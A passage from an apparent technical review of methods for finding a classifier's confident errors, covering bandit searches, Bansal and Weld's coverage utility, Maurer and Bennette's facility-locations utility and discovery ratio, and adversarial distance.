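The results for discounted UCB are also hard to reconcile with its formula. Suppose there are 20 regions and δ is 0.5. After the first round, the only draw from the region drawn first has weight 0.5^19, or about 0.000002, which gives that region a bonus of about 850. The region drawn second has a bonus of about 600. Observed utilities differ by at most 1.2, so they can't affect the choice, and the algorithm cycles through the regions in a fixed order whatever it finds. The same happens with 20 regions at δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.8, so all three settings should have done about as well as picking regions at random.

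Yet the setting mattered, and discounted UCB beat UCB. Either DSP produced very few regions or the researchers implemented the discount differently, perhaps by counting only a region's own draws. The paper does not give the number of regions.

δ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are poor settings for the algorithm that Garivier and Moulines analysed. The two main terms in their regret bound balance when 1 − δ is roughly the square root of the number of changes divided by the number of plays. One change in 200 plays gives a δ of about 0.93. A baseline with δ above 0.9 would have been a harder test for UUB.

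### The whole method against simpler searches

For someone with a label budget, the most important comparison is between the full method, DSP followed by UUB, and strategies that need no regions. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested random sampling, most-uncertain sampling and two searches based on distance from the training data. *Least average similarity* labels the B pool cases with the largest average distance to all the training cases, and *least maximum similarity* labels the B pool cases farthest from their nearest training case.

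Both distance-based searches look for cases unlike anything in the training data, on the theory that a classifier is most likely to be wrong there. They also need the training data, which the searcher in this problem is not supposed to have.

DSP with UUB had the lowest cumulative regret on all four datasets, including the Amazon reviews, where nobody had planted the errors. These results, too, appear only as curves, which support the claim that guided search found more errors than random sampling in these experiments but give no figure for how many labels it would save.

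The distance-based searches had extra information and still did worse. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't explain why, but the photographs suggest a reason. A white dog has the colour of many training cats and the shape of the training dogs, so it may not be far from the training data. The classifier misclassifies it because the dog combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. A search for outliers would use its labels on odd photographs, such as blurred ones, that the classifier may well get right.

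The bandit may have beaten most-uncertain sampling because the features separated errors from correct predictions among cases with similar confidence scores, as DSP is meant to do. Or the scores may have been unreliable, as they often are when cases differ from the training data. If an error was as likely at a confidence of 0.95 as at 0.66, ranking by confidence would be little better than random sampling. Calibrating the classifiers first would have distinguished between these explanations.

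The appendix repeats the comparison with four other kinds of classifier, each on a different dataset: logistic regression on the photographs, random forests on the subjectivity data, a support vector machine on the sentiment data, and a neural network with five hidden layers on the Amazon reviews. This is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on decision trees. But a difference between two of these experiments could come from the classifier or from the data.

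### Which regions the search visited

Lakkaraju and colleagues tracked how often UUB drew from three of the photograph regions: white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The training data contained white cats but no white or brown dogs. UUB drew from the white cats only a few times because the classifier was usually right about them. It returned to the brown dogs often. It drew from the chihuahuas often at first, then stopped.

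The researchers explain the chihuahua result by saying that the region held fewer errors and UUB had found them all. The discount is meant to track a falling error rate, but random draws rarely use up a region's errors long before its other cases. In a region of 20 cases with 5 errors, the last error turns up, on average, between the 17th and 18th draws. If UUB did find every error, it had probably drawn most of the region by then, and removing empty regions would have had much the same effect as discounting.

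During those early draws, UUB received the same reward for each additional chihuahua as for the first, which is why Bansal and Weld complain that it returns near-duplicates. Lakkaraju and colleagues anticipate a version of this complaint, suggesting that an error of a given type could become less valuable once the searcher has found enough examples, for instance after telling the engineers who maintain the classifier about them.

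### Retraining on the errors

The errors can also serve as new training data. In the appendix, Lakkaraju and colleagues periodically retrain a decision tree on the unknown unknowns found in the Amazon reviews. They report preliminary results showing that its performance improves.

The improvement in performance is not surprising. The classifier had learned only from electronics reviews, so almost any labelled book reviews would probably help it. A comparison with retraining on the same number of randomly chosen book reviews would be needed to show that the search itself helped. Random reviews might even be better training data, because every unknown unknown in this experiment is a negative review that the classifier labelled positive. A classifier retrained on these errors alone could start to label too many reviews negative.

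## Rewarding errors that cover the cases

UUB received the same reward for finding its tenth misclassified chihuahua as for its first. That suits someone who wants a long list of errors, but Bansal and Weld write for users who want to know where a rented classifier fails. They therefore made the value of an error depend on which errors the search has already found, and replaced the bandit with a greedy search.

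### What a fixed reward leaves out

They consider the utility function of Lakkaraju and colleagues without its labelling cost, so that every error is worth 1, and find three faults in it.

Near-duplicate errors receive the full reward. After five misclassified white chihuahuas, a sixth receives the same reward as the first misclassified brown dog, although the brown dog would reveal a fault that nobody had noticed.

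The reward also doesn't depend on how much of a *blind spot*, a part of feature space where the classifier is systematically wrong, the errors cover. Five errors from one corner of a blind spot earn the same reward as five spread across it, but only the spread-out errors show how far it extends.

Finally, a rare error, such as one on an odd photograph that resembles nothing else in the pool, counts as much as an error in a crowded part of feature space, where many future cases will probably fall. This objection is more debatable, because the harm an error does depends on its severity as well as its frequency, and a medical classifier might do the most damage on a rare disease. Bansal and Weld accept that the right utility depends on the purpose of the search, and theirs is meant for understanding a classifier's limits.

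A bandit makes the duplication worse because it keeps returning to the region where errors have been densest. Bansal and Weld looked at the first five errors that an optimal bandit policy found in their version of the cat and dog photographs, where the errors are cats that the classifier labelled as dogs. Most were mackerel tabbies (striped cats) near a cage. The first five errors from their own method were more varied, though five photographs are only an illustration.

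### The coverage utility

The replacement borrows an idea from sensor placement. A thermometer in one corner of a room tells you roughly how warm it is nearby, so a second thermometer beside it adds little. In the same way, Bansal and Weld treat a discovered error as "explaining" the classifier's behaviour on similar cases. If S is the set of errors found so far, then

utility of S = Σ confidence(x) × (similarity between x and the most similar error in S)

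where the sum runs over every case x in the pool, and the utility is 0 while S is empty. The similarity between a case and an error is

sim(x, s) = e^(−d(x, s)/σ)

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance between their features and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. It is 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance σ and 0.05 at distance 3σ. Bansal and Weld call this function Gaussian, but a Gaussian would square the distance, which would bring the similarity at 3σ down to about 0.01 or less. An error therefore reaches further under the printed formula than under the one they name.

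Suppose the pool holds five cases, three in group A and two in group B. Similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 across groups, and every case has a confidence of 0.8. The table shows how well each case is covered after different discoveries.

| Errors found | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.40 |
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 3.1 = 2.48 |
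| A1 and B1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 4.7 = 3.76 |

The first error in A earns 2.40. After that, a second error in A earns 0.08, because it only raises its own coverage from 0.9 to 1, while an error in B earns 1.36. A fixed reward would give a total of 2 for either pair, two errors in A or one in each group. If the searcher had found B1 first, B1 would have earned 1.76, less than A1 did, because group B has fewer cases to cover.

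The utility's behavior depends on σ. If σ is tiny, each error covers only itself, and the utility is the sum of the errors' own confidence scores. This is close to a fixed reward for each error, since every score in the pool lies between τ and 1. If σ is huge, the first error covers the whole pool and later ones add nothing. Bansal and Weld do not report the value they used or how they chose it.

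The confidence weight is meant to steer the search toward cases where the classifier is most confident, but Bennette and colleagues point out that it rewards errors near confident cases without directly rewarding confident errors. An error scored 0.66 with ten neighbours scored 0.95, all at similarity 0.9, earns 0.66 + 10 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 9.2. An error scored 0.97 with ten neighbours scored 0.70 at the same similarity earns about 7.3, although it is the more surprising mistake.

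An error also earns credit for covering cases that the classifier got right. If the searcher has labelled A2 and A3 and found both correct, A1 still earns 2.40. An isolated error among correct predictions therefore earns as much as the first error found in a region where the classifier is always wrong, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes isolated errors. Bansal and Weld mention, as future work, that correct predictions could help mark the boundary of a blind spot.

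The coverage utility gives almost no reward for a second error from the same group, even though that error would help distinguish a stray mistake from a pattern. Other designs reduce the reward more gradually. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) studies searches for rare items of several classes, such as chemical compounds that might become drugs. Its default reward for finding m items of one class is log(m + 1), so the first item adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding failures in language models, rewards both the number of distinct kinds of failure and the amount of supporting evidence for each.

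### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Finding the best set of errors under the coverage utility is intractable, even when every error is known. If similarity were always 0 or 1, the utility would be the total confidence of the cases near a chosen error. Choosing B errors to maximize it would then be closely related to the set cover problem in DSP's pattern selection.

The utility does have a helpful property, *submodularity*, which is the mathematical form of diminishing returns. A function f of sets is submodular if adding an item to a small set raises f by at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains the small one:

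f(A with e) − f(A) ≥ f(B with e) − f(B), whenever B contains everything in A

The coverage utility is also *monotone*, meaning that finding another error never lowers it.

Bansal and Weld's proof looks at one pool case at a time. Let x be a case and s a newly found error. If s is more similar to x than any earlier error was, the coverage of x rises by the difference, and otherwise it doesn't change. The gain from x is therefore

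confidence(x) × max(0, sim(x, s) − best similarity so far)

For each case, the best similarity so far is at least as high when the searcher has found more errors, so the gain from adding s is no larger. Summing over all the cases preserves the inequality. If s turns out not to be an error, the gain is 0 for both sets and the inequality still holds.

Submodularity matters because it gives greedy search a performance guarantee. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if a function is monotone and submodular and starts at zero, repeatedly adding the item with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a set of the same size. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) builds partly on this result.

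Suppose the greedy search has reached utility U and the best set of B errors would reach U*. Adding those B errors to the current set would bring its utility to at least U*. Because returns diminish, their separate gains over the current set must add up to at least the gap U* − U, so at least one of them must close 1/B of the gap or more. The greedy search picks an error that does at least as well. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of U*, which is always less than 1/e, so the search reaches more than 1 − 1/e of U*, or about 63%. Golovin and Krause add that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share for every problem of this kind, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

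To add the error with the largest gain, however, the searcher must know which cases are errors.

### The search itself

A real searcher doesn't know in advance which cases are errors, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates the probability φ(q) that case q is an error. It multiplies φ(q) by the utility q would add if it were an error, queries the oracle about the case with the largest product, updates the estimates, and repeats until the budget runs out.

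Their pseudocode is slightly ambiguous. It multiplies φ(q) by an "expected" gain that the text defines as already using φ, which taken literally would count the probability twice. This can change the search. A case with probability 0.4 and a potential gain of 1 ranks below one with probability 0.2 and a potential gain of 3 if φ counts once (0.4 against 0.6), but above it if φ counts twice (0.16 against 0.12). They probably meant to count φ once, because that gives an expected gain.

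The two versions of the algorithm start with different estimates. *Greedy-uniform* gives every case the same prior probability of being an error. *Greedy-conf* bases the prior on the classifier's confidence, presumably as one minus the score, so a case scored 0.8 starts at 0.2.

The Greedy-conf prior favours low-confidence cases, and this outweighs the extra weight the utility gives to confident ones. A case scored 0.70 starts with an error probability of 0.30, and a case scored 0.95 starts with 0.05. If each case's neighbours have scores like its own, the confidence weights are 0.70 and 0.95, and the products are 0.21 and 0.05. A group of white dogs scored at 0.95 would therefore need more than four times as many members as a group scored at 0.70 for the search to try it first. In its early steps, Greedy-conf resembles most-uncertain sampling, except that it favours dense regions and avoids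 repeats.

The answers then change the estimates through clusters. Bansal and Weld group the pool with kmeans-both, the two-step version of k-means, instead of DSP. After each answer they recompute the probability for every case in the same cluster:

φ(x) = (λ × prior(x) + errors found in the cluster) ÷ (λ + questions asked in the cluster)

If λ is 2, the prior is 0.2, and three questions in a cluster have turned up two errors, then φ is (0.4 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.48, compared with a raw rate of 0.67. The constant λ acts like a number of imaginary questions with errors at the prior rate, so one or two lucky errors don't move the estimate too far. UUB's averages don't include this adjustment.

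The prior's influence also fades as evidence accumulates. The φ of a case scored 0.70 starts out six times that of a case scored 0.95, but after the same three answers most of that difference would be gone, with values of 0.52 and 0.42. The search can therefore come to label confident cases in a cluster where the classifier is doing badly.

According to Bansal and Weld, the greedy search and their version of UUB both take time proportional to B²N², where N is the number of cases in the pool. Most-uncertain sampling only has to sort the scores. Storing each case's highest similarity to the errors found so far would remove one factor of B from the greedy search, because it would not have to compare each case with every earlier error again. In any case, computing usually costs much less than paying people to label cases.

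Later work on testing other kinds of systems also combines predicted failure with diversity. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a stand-in that is easier to run than the system under test, along with a model of the results so far, to choose each new batch of likely failures until a fixed budget runs out.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

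Bansal and Weld say their search has no worst-case bound because any question may return a correct prediction and earn no reward. But unrewarded questions alone would not rule out a bound.

Golovin and Krause consider a planner who installs sensors one at a time. Each sensor may be broken and cover nothing, and the planner learns whether it works before placing the next. For such problems they define *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the expected gain from an item, given everything observed so far, never rises as the planner observes more. If this holds and no expected gain is negative, the greedy strategy achieves on average at least 63% of the best adaptive strategy's value. The best adaptive strategy does not know in advance which sensors work either, so it is a fairer standard than a searcher who knows every error.

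They prove that the property holds for any monotone submodular utility if the sensors fail independently with known probabilities. The coverage search would therefore have its guarantee if the cases were errors independently of one another and the searcher knew each case's probability of being an error.

But the search relies on errors not being independent. Finding that one white dog is misclassified raises the estimated probability that others are, and this can break adaptive submodularity. Suppose two cases belong to the same cluster but are so far apart that neither covers the other's neighbours, and each would add 1.2 to the utility if it were an error. With a prior of 0.2, the expected gain from each is 0.24. The searcher asks about one and learns that it is an error. If λ is 2, the update raises the other's probability of being an error to (0.4 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.47, and its expected gain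 to 0.56. Under adaptive submodularity, an observation can never increase a case's expected gain, but here it more than doubles it.

Correlation doesn't always have this effect. In the five-case example, the reward for a second error in group A is a thirtieth of the reward for the first, so its probability would have to rise more than thirtyfold to compensate. The property is most likely to fail when σ is small compared with the clusters, and Bansal and Weld chose their similarity function so that each error would cover "only a small neighborhood".

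If errors were independent, there would also be less reason to search step by step. For independent sensor failures, Golovin and Krause cite a proof that the best plan fixed in advance earns at least 63% of what the best adaptive strategy does. The guarantee is therefore safest when earlier answers are least useful for deciding where to search next.

In the correlated setting, the greedy rule ignores the value of learning. It picks the same case whether one question remains or forty. With forty left, it could be worth asking about a case in a large, untested cluster even if its immediate expected gain is low, because finding an error there would change the next thirty questions. UUB's exploration bonus rewards such questions, but only crudely.

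No practical rule can fix the problem completely. Golovin and Krause construct "treasure hunting" problems in which the states of a few items encode where the valuable ones are, and a searcher who doesn't happen to look at those few has almost no chance of finding the valuable ones. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) uses a similar construction to prove that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any constant fraction of the best policy's expected result, even when every find is worth the same. This setting matches the objective of Lakkaraju and colleagues without the labelling cost, so a fixed reward would not remove the difficulty. Nguyen and Garnett extend the theorem to rewards with diminishing returns within each class.

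These are worst cases, and nobody expects a classifier's errors to form a secret code. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) takes a milder approach. It measures how close a problem comes to adaptive submodularity with a ratio between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the property holds exactly, and derives guarantees for the greedy strategy from that ratio. To use the ratio here, a searcher would need a trustworthy probability model of where the errors lie.

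Nguyen and Garnett also propose a policy that looks ahead. For each candidate question and each possible answer, it estimates the outcome of spending the remaining budget on a single batch of cases, then chooses the question with the best average outcome. It explores more when more of the budget is left, and it has no exploration constant to set. In their experiments, which include drug discovery, it found larger and better-balanced collections than the policies it was compared with. However, it assumes that the classes are known from the start, and someone looking for a classifier's blind spots doesn't yet know what kinds of error there are.

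### The rebuilt datasets

Bansal and Weld tested their algorithms on their rebuilt versions of the four datasets, limiting each test set to 5,000 cases. They also changed the classifiers, using logistic regression on single words instead of decision trees for the texts, and a small neural network with two convolutional and three linear layers for the photographs.

For the sentiment and subjectivity sentences, they trained a decision tree on the training half, randomly picked a leaf where most sentences belonged to the negative (non-critical) class, and deleted all the sentences in it. The Amazon task was much the same as before, with 50,000 electronics reviews for training.

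The photographs changed the most. The rebuilt training half still lacks black cats but has dogs of every colour, and the critical class is now "dog" instead of "cat". The planted errors are black cats labelled as dogs, which lay outside the original pool. The bias is also weaker because colour no longer fully separates the classes. A black animal in the training data is always a dog, but a white or brown one could be either.

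To find the black cats, Bansal and Weld asked crowd workers to rate each animal's blackness from 1 to 5, and counted only those rated 5, with no patches of another colour. The workers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 on a sample of 100 images (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A striped tabby should not have been rated 5, so the tabbies the bandit kept finding were apparently not the planted errors.

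The cage in those photographs may be related to how Bansal and Weld measured the distance between images. They used raw pixel values, after reducing the number of dimensions, so two photographs with the same background can be closer than two photographs of one cat in different poses. On this dataset, "covering" a case therefore partly means having a similar layout and brightness, which may have little to do with why the classifier went wrong. For the texts, the distance depended on which words occur, which is probably a better guide.

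### Results

Greedy-conf beat Greedy-uniform on all four datasets, so the confidence scores were of some use in locating errors. Greedy-conf also achieved higher coverage utility than UUB and most-uncertain sampling on every dataset. Bansal and Weld report its average gain over UUB and the average share it achieved of the utility of a greedy search given every error in advance.

| Dataset | Gain over UUB | Share of the all-knowing greedy search |
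|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 24.08% | 63.12% |
| Sentiment | 42.67% | 58.75% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.89% | 73.54% |
| Photographs | 46.37% | 48.27% |

The mean of the last column is 60.9%, as the paper's abstract reports. The all-knowing search, which Bansal and Weld call a tractable upper bound, is itself greedy, and the theorem guarantees only that it reaches 63% of the true optimum. In the worst case, 60.9% of its utility would be about 38% of the best possible. It is still a very demanding standard, because it never asks about a correct prediction.

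The share is highest on the Amazon reviews, the only dataset without planted errors, and lowest on the photographs. Pixel distances may be a poor guide for searching the photographs. The share may also depend on how common errors are in each pool, since a searcher wastes fewer questions where errors are common. Bansal and Weld don't report the error rates, so the results can't separate these two explanations.

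UUB's poor performance is unsurprising, because it aims to find many errors and the coverage utility gives very little reward for many errors in one place. Under a fixed reward, a region's expected reward stays the same as the search proceeds, but under the coverage utility it falls with each error found, because the region's cases are already partly covered. Bansal and Weld helped UUB a little by having it choose only the cluster and using a greedy rule to pick the case with the highest expected reward within it. This worked better than drawing a case at random, but they did not give UUB the regions that DSP uses.

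Even so, UUB performed worse than most-uncertain sampling, which it had beaten in the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues. The utility, the classifiers, the regions and the data had all changed, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The table therefore compares Greedy-conf with the weaker of its two main rivals. Greedy-conf's lead over most-uncertain sampling appears only in plotted curves, and it must be smaller than the lead over UUB. The experiments include no random sampling and no count of the errors each method found, so they don't show how many errors Greedy-conf gave up for variety. Bansal and Weld published their code and data, and when Maurer and Bennette used them to rerun the comparison, most-uncertain sampling earned more coverage utility than the coverage-based search on all four datasets.

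## Searching for errors the confidence scores do not predict

Maurer and Bennette ran that comparison as part of a wider criticism of the earlier searches, which reward finding errors even when errors are no more common than the scores imply. They argue from the position of someone who has to act on the predictions. If a bank's classifier marks a batch of payments as legitimate with a score of 0.8, the bank can expect one in five to be fraudulent and set aside staff to check them. If two in five are fraudulent, the bank has planned for only half the fraud, and it can't tell this from the scores. Even if the bank can't afford enough labels to retrain the classifier, it may have enough to estimate the overconfidence and correct the scores.

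The published version of the paper measures overconfidence across all cases with the same score, so in the calibrated pool where every animal scores 0.95, the white dogs' measured overconfidence is zero. Maurer and Bennette's search uses features as well as scores, so it could in principle single out the dogs even though their definition does not.

### The disputed re-run

Maurer and Bennette both object that the coverage utility rewards finding errors near confident cases but ignores the errors' own confidence scores. Cases with similar scores need not be close in feature space, so a searcher can gain utility by finding easy errors just above the confidence threshold τ. Most-uncertain sampling should therefore do well, and it did in the re-run.

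| | Bansal and Weld | Maurer and Bennette |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One test set of up to 5,000 per dataset | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases per dataset |
| Labels | 50 in their plotted comparison of priors | 100 |
| Text classifiers | Logistic regression on single words | The same |
| Photograph classifier | 2 convolutional and 3 linear layers | 8 convolutional and 2 linear layers |
| More coverage utility | Coverage search, on all four datasets | Most-uncertain sampling, on all four datasets |

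Chance probably doesn't explain a reversal on all four datasets, since the re-run compared medians over 1,000 samples. The different photograph classifier can't explain it either, because the text results reversed too.

A more likely cause is σ, the reach of each error's coverage, which neither Bansal and Weld nor Maurer and Bennette reported. A small σ brings the utility close to a count of errors, which favours most-uncertain sampling. The smaller samples have a similar effect, because a case has fewer close neighbours in a sample of 1,000 than in the full test set of 5,000, so each error covers fewer cases for a fixed σ.

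The search itself may also have changed. Maurer and Bennette took the datasets from Bansal and Weld's repository but do not say whether the search code came from there. Their printed formula for the coverage search has no sum over the pool and doesn't subtract the coverage already achieved. The formula may only be shorthand, but if their program followed it, the search they tested mostly picked probable errors and lacked the preference for unexplored areas that was the original search's main advantage. They also don't say whether the search started from the confidence-based prior or the weaker uniform one.

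Maurer and Bennette inspected the chosen cases and saw that most-uncertain sampling had found more errors than the coverage search. They conclude that the coverage utility rewards quantity. In the published version, they partly explain the result by noting that, on the subjectivity and sentiment data, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, where most-uncertain sampling begins.

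That doesn't cover the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where overconfidence was greatest at higher scores. But the most overconfident cases need not have the highest error rate. If a classifier is right on 70% of the cases it scores 0.9 and 66% of the cases it scores 0.66, it is overconfident only at 0.9, but errors are slightly more common at 0.66. Most-uncertain sampling would find more errors on such data and score higher on any utility that mainly counts errors.

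In a later experiment that did use Bansal and Weld's code, Bennette and colleagues found that the coverage search achieved high coverage utility on three image datasets, and that sampling the lowest-confidence cases also did very well. This fits the claim that a search can achieve high utility by finding many low-confidence errors, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the coverage search reliably does worse than sampling the lowest-confidence cases.

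### The facility-locations utility

Maurer and Bennette's replacement takes its name from a problem in logistics: where to build warehouses so that the building is worthwhile and no customer is far from one. Here the discovered errors are the warehouses and the pool cases are the customers. If S is the set of errors found so far, then

utility of S = Σ log(1/(1 − confidence(s))) − (average distance from a pool case to its nearest error in S)

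where the sum runs over the errors s in S, and the average is over the entire pool.

If cases with confidence c are wrong at the rate the score implies, a searcher who samples them at random needs 1/(1 − c) labels on average to find an error. That is about 3 labels at 0.65, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The reward for finding an error is the logarithm of this number, or 1.05, 2.30 and 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Without the logarithm, an error at 0.99 would earn about 35 times the reward of one at 0.65. Maurer and Bennette used it to avoid sending a searcher with a small labeling budget after extremely rare errors.

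The reward depends on the error's own score, which avoids the problem Maurer and Bennette raised in their objection to the coverage utility, but it brings back part of the problem that Bansal and Weld set out to fix. Suppose a pool has 1,000 cases, and finding an error in a new blind spot would reduce the distance to the nearest found error from 2 to 0.5 for 100 of them. The average distance falls by 100 × 1.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.15. If the error's confidence is 0.9, it earns 2.30 + 0.15 = 2.45, while a near-duplicate of an earlier error with the same confidence earns 2.30. Diversity would count for more if the distances were larger, so the balance depends on the units of the features. Maurer and Bennette note that a user could rescale the confidence and distance parts separately.

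### Estimating where the errors are

As in the coverage search, the rule is greedy. For each unlabelled case q, with estimated error probability φ(q), it computes

φ(q) × (utility if q is an error − utility now)

and asks the oracle about the case with the largest result. The printed rule is longer because it averages over the two possible answers, but it gives the same ranking, since a correct prediction leaves the utility unchanged.

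To estimate φ, Maurer and Bennette replace the clusters of the earlier searches with a logistic regression. They fit it to all the cases labelled so far, and refit it after every answer:

φ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ × confidence(x) + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the case's features and the β values are the fitted weights. Until the oracle has revealed at least one error and one correct prediction, the search can't fit the model, so it sets φ to one minus the confidence.

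With a logistic model, the searcher does not have to choose clusters in advance, and an answer anywhere in the pool can affect the estimates everywhere else. However, with the confidence held fixed, the model's error probability rises steadily in one direction through feature space. It can represent "the whiter the animal, the more likely an error", but not a pocket of errors surrounded by correct predictions, which a cluster could capture.

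The printed formula is also restricted because it lacks the constant term that a logistic regression normally includes. Suppose the classifier is calibrated and the other features are left out. If a model of this form gives cases scored 0.8 the correct error probability of 20%, it must give cases scored 0.95 a probability of about 16%, when the true rate is 5%. A search using this estimate would treat the classifier as overconfident when it isn't. The omission may be a slip in the paper, since most software adds the constant by default.

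### Which scores the search prefers

For a calibrated classifier, it is possible to work out where the search will look before it has learned anything. The error probability of a case with confidence c is then 1 − c, and if the distance term is left out, the expected reward is

(1 − c) × log(1/(1 − c))

With p = 1 − c, the expected reward is −p log p, which peaks at p = 1/e (about 0.37), or a confidence of about 0.63. The threshold is 0.65, just past the peak, so the expected reward falls as confidence rises across the pool. The search therefore starts with the least confident cases in the pool, as most-uncertain sampling does. The distance term strengthens this tendency because its reward for covering neighbours doesn't depend on the error's confidence, and less confident cases are more likely to be errors.

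| Confidence | Reward for an error | Expected reward if calibrated | Error rate needed to match a calibrated case at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.23 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 8% |

The last column shows how high the logistic model's estimated error rate must be before the search moves to higher scores. Cases scored 0.9 should be wrong 10% of the time, and they rank equally with ordinary cases at 0.65 once the model estimates their error rate at 16%. For cases scored 0.99, the estimate has to rise from 1% to 8%. The search therefore moves to higher scores only where the answers so far have suggested overconfidence, and at very high scores the evidence has to be strong. A group scored 0.99 with an error rate of 5% contains five times as many errors as it should, but the search would still choose ordinary cases at 0.65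 first.

The rule is least clear before the search finds its first error. No pool case has a nearest error yet, so the distance part of the utility is undefined, and Maurer and Bennette do not say what value they gave it. If they set the starting utility to 0 and the average distance is larger than the rewards, finding the first error would lower the utility. The rule would then favour the cases least likely to be errors, and the search could use many labels before finding one. A large penalty for having no errors would instead make the search start with the least confident cases.

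### The standardised discovery ratio

Each search aims at its own utility, so comparing them on any one utility favours the search built for it. Maurer and Bennette therefore introduced a separate measure, the *standardised discovery ratio* (SDR):

SDR = errors found ÷ Σ (1 − confidence of each labelled case)

The ratio divides the number of errors a search finds by the number expected from the confidence scores. If a search labels 100 cases with an average confidence of 0.8, the expected number is 20. If it finds 32 errors, the ratio is 32 ÷ 20 = 1.6. This measure adapts the standardised mortality ratio, which compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risks.

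For a calibrated classifier, random sampling and most-uncertain sampling both have an expected ratio of about 1, so the measure removes the advantage that most-uncertain sampling gets just by labelling low-confidence cases.

The ratio of observed errors to the number expected from the confidence scores is biased towards high scores. Suppose cases scored 0.99 are right 97% of the time and cases scored 0.65 are right half the time. The ratio is 3 for the first group and 1.43 for the second, although the first group's scores are off by 0.02 and the second's by 0.15. The ratio is also noisy at high scores. Fifty cases with an average confidence of 0.97 would be expected to contain 1.5 errors, so one extra error raises the ratio by 0.67.

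A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a classifier is overconfident in the sense Maurer and Bennette defined. Bennette and colleagues prove only that if a large random sample has an expected ratio above 1, then at some confidence level the classifier is right less often than its scores imply. They warn that the proof does not carry over to cases chosen by a search. In the white dogs example, a searcher who labelled only the 50 dogs would find 50 errors where the scores implied 2.5, a ratio of 20, even though the pool is perfectly calibrated. That high ratio reflects a successful search for blind spots, although the classifier is not overconfident by Maurer and Bennette's definition.

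### Results on the four datasets

Maurer and Bennette compared the facility-locations search with the coverage search, the bandit and most-uncertain sampling on Bansal and Weld's four datasets. They again used 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases, with 100 labels each. Their conference poster gives the range of scores in which each classifier was most overconfident.

| Dataset | Most overconfident scores | Standardised discovery ratio |
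|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.65 to 0.8 | Similar for all four methods |
| Sentiment | 0.65 to 0.8 | Similar for all four methods |
| Amazon reviews | 0.85 to 1.0 | Facility locations typically highest |
| Photographs | 0.75 to 0.95 | Facility locations typically highest |

On the photographs, the median ratio for the facility-locations search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and most-uncertain sampling. This is the clearest gain in the paper, but the errors in that dataset were planted. The facility-locations search also did best on the Amazon reviews, where the errors were not planted, but the text gives no number.

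The comparison includes no random sampling. These classifiers are overconfident, so a random sample would probably also have a ratio above 1, and the results aren't enough to determine how much of each method's ratio comes from the search. The 1,000 samples come from the same four test sets, so they measure how much the results vary with the choice of cases, but each dataset represents only one classifier with one kind of bias.

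Maurer and Bennette also repeated their earlier comparison of the facility-locations search with most-uncertain sampling, this time scoring both on the facility-locations utility. In the published version, most-uncertain sampling did better on the subjectivity and sentiment data, while the facility-locations search typically did better, though less consistently, on the Amazon reviews and the photographs. Maurer and Bennette argue that the two losses support their utility, since the overconfidence on those datasets lay just above the threshold and a good utility should reward a method that looks there. That is reasonable, but the same argument would equally excuse the coverage search for losing to most-uncertain sampling on those two datasets.

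The poster acknowledges that the search's learning "can be slow and inconsistent" and calls for a way to choose the first cases without using labels.

### Adversarial distance

In 2020, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti published a way to search for image classifiers' errors that the confidence scores do not predict. It uses *adversarial* images, which are altered just enough to make a classifier change its answer. The search measures how large an alteration each image needs, compared with other images that have similar confidence scores.

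1. For each image in the pool, an attack program looks for a slightly altered copy that the classifier puts in the other class.
2. The size of the alteration is the mean absolute difference between the two images, pixel by pixel.
3. A smooth curve, fitted to all the pool images by a method called LOESS, gives the typical size of the alteration at each confidence score.
4. The *adversarial distance* of an image is the size of its own alteration minus the typical size at its score.
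5. The searcher asks the oracle about the image with the lowest adversarial distance, then the next lowest, until the budget runs out.

Suppose two images both have a score of 0.95, and images with this score typically change class after an alteration of 0.010 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first changes class at 0.004, its adversarial distance is −0.006. If the second changes class at 0.013, its distance is +0.003. The searcher queries the first image much sooner.

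Subtracting the typical size is essential because the classifier is usually less confident about images near its decision boundary, where small alterations are enough to change its prediction. Ranking images by raw alteration size would mostly put low-confidence images first, much like most-uncertain sampling.

Unlike every other guided search described so far, the procedure fixes the whole list of cases in advance, so several people can label them at once. However, it can't use the oracle's answers to follow up a discovery. If the first ten cases are all errors on white dogs, the eleventh case does not change.

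### Why a small alteration might signal an error

Bennette and colleagues rely on two earlier findings. First, image classifiers use *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well in the training data but have little to do with how people recognise the object, and that small alterations easily destroy. Second, the images easiest to alter can expose a classifier's biases. For example, one classifier confidently mistook street lights against a blue sky for traffic lights.

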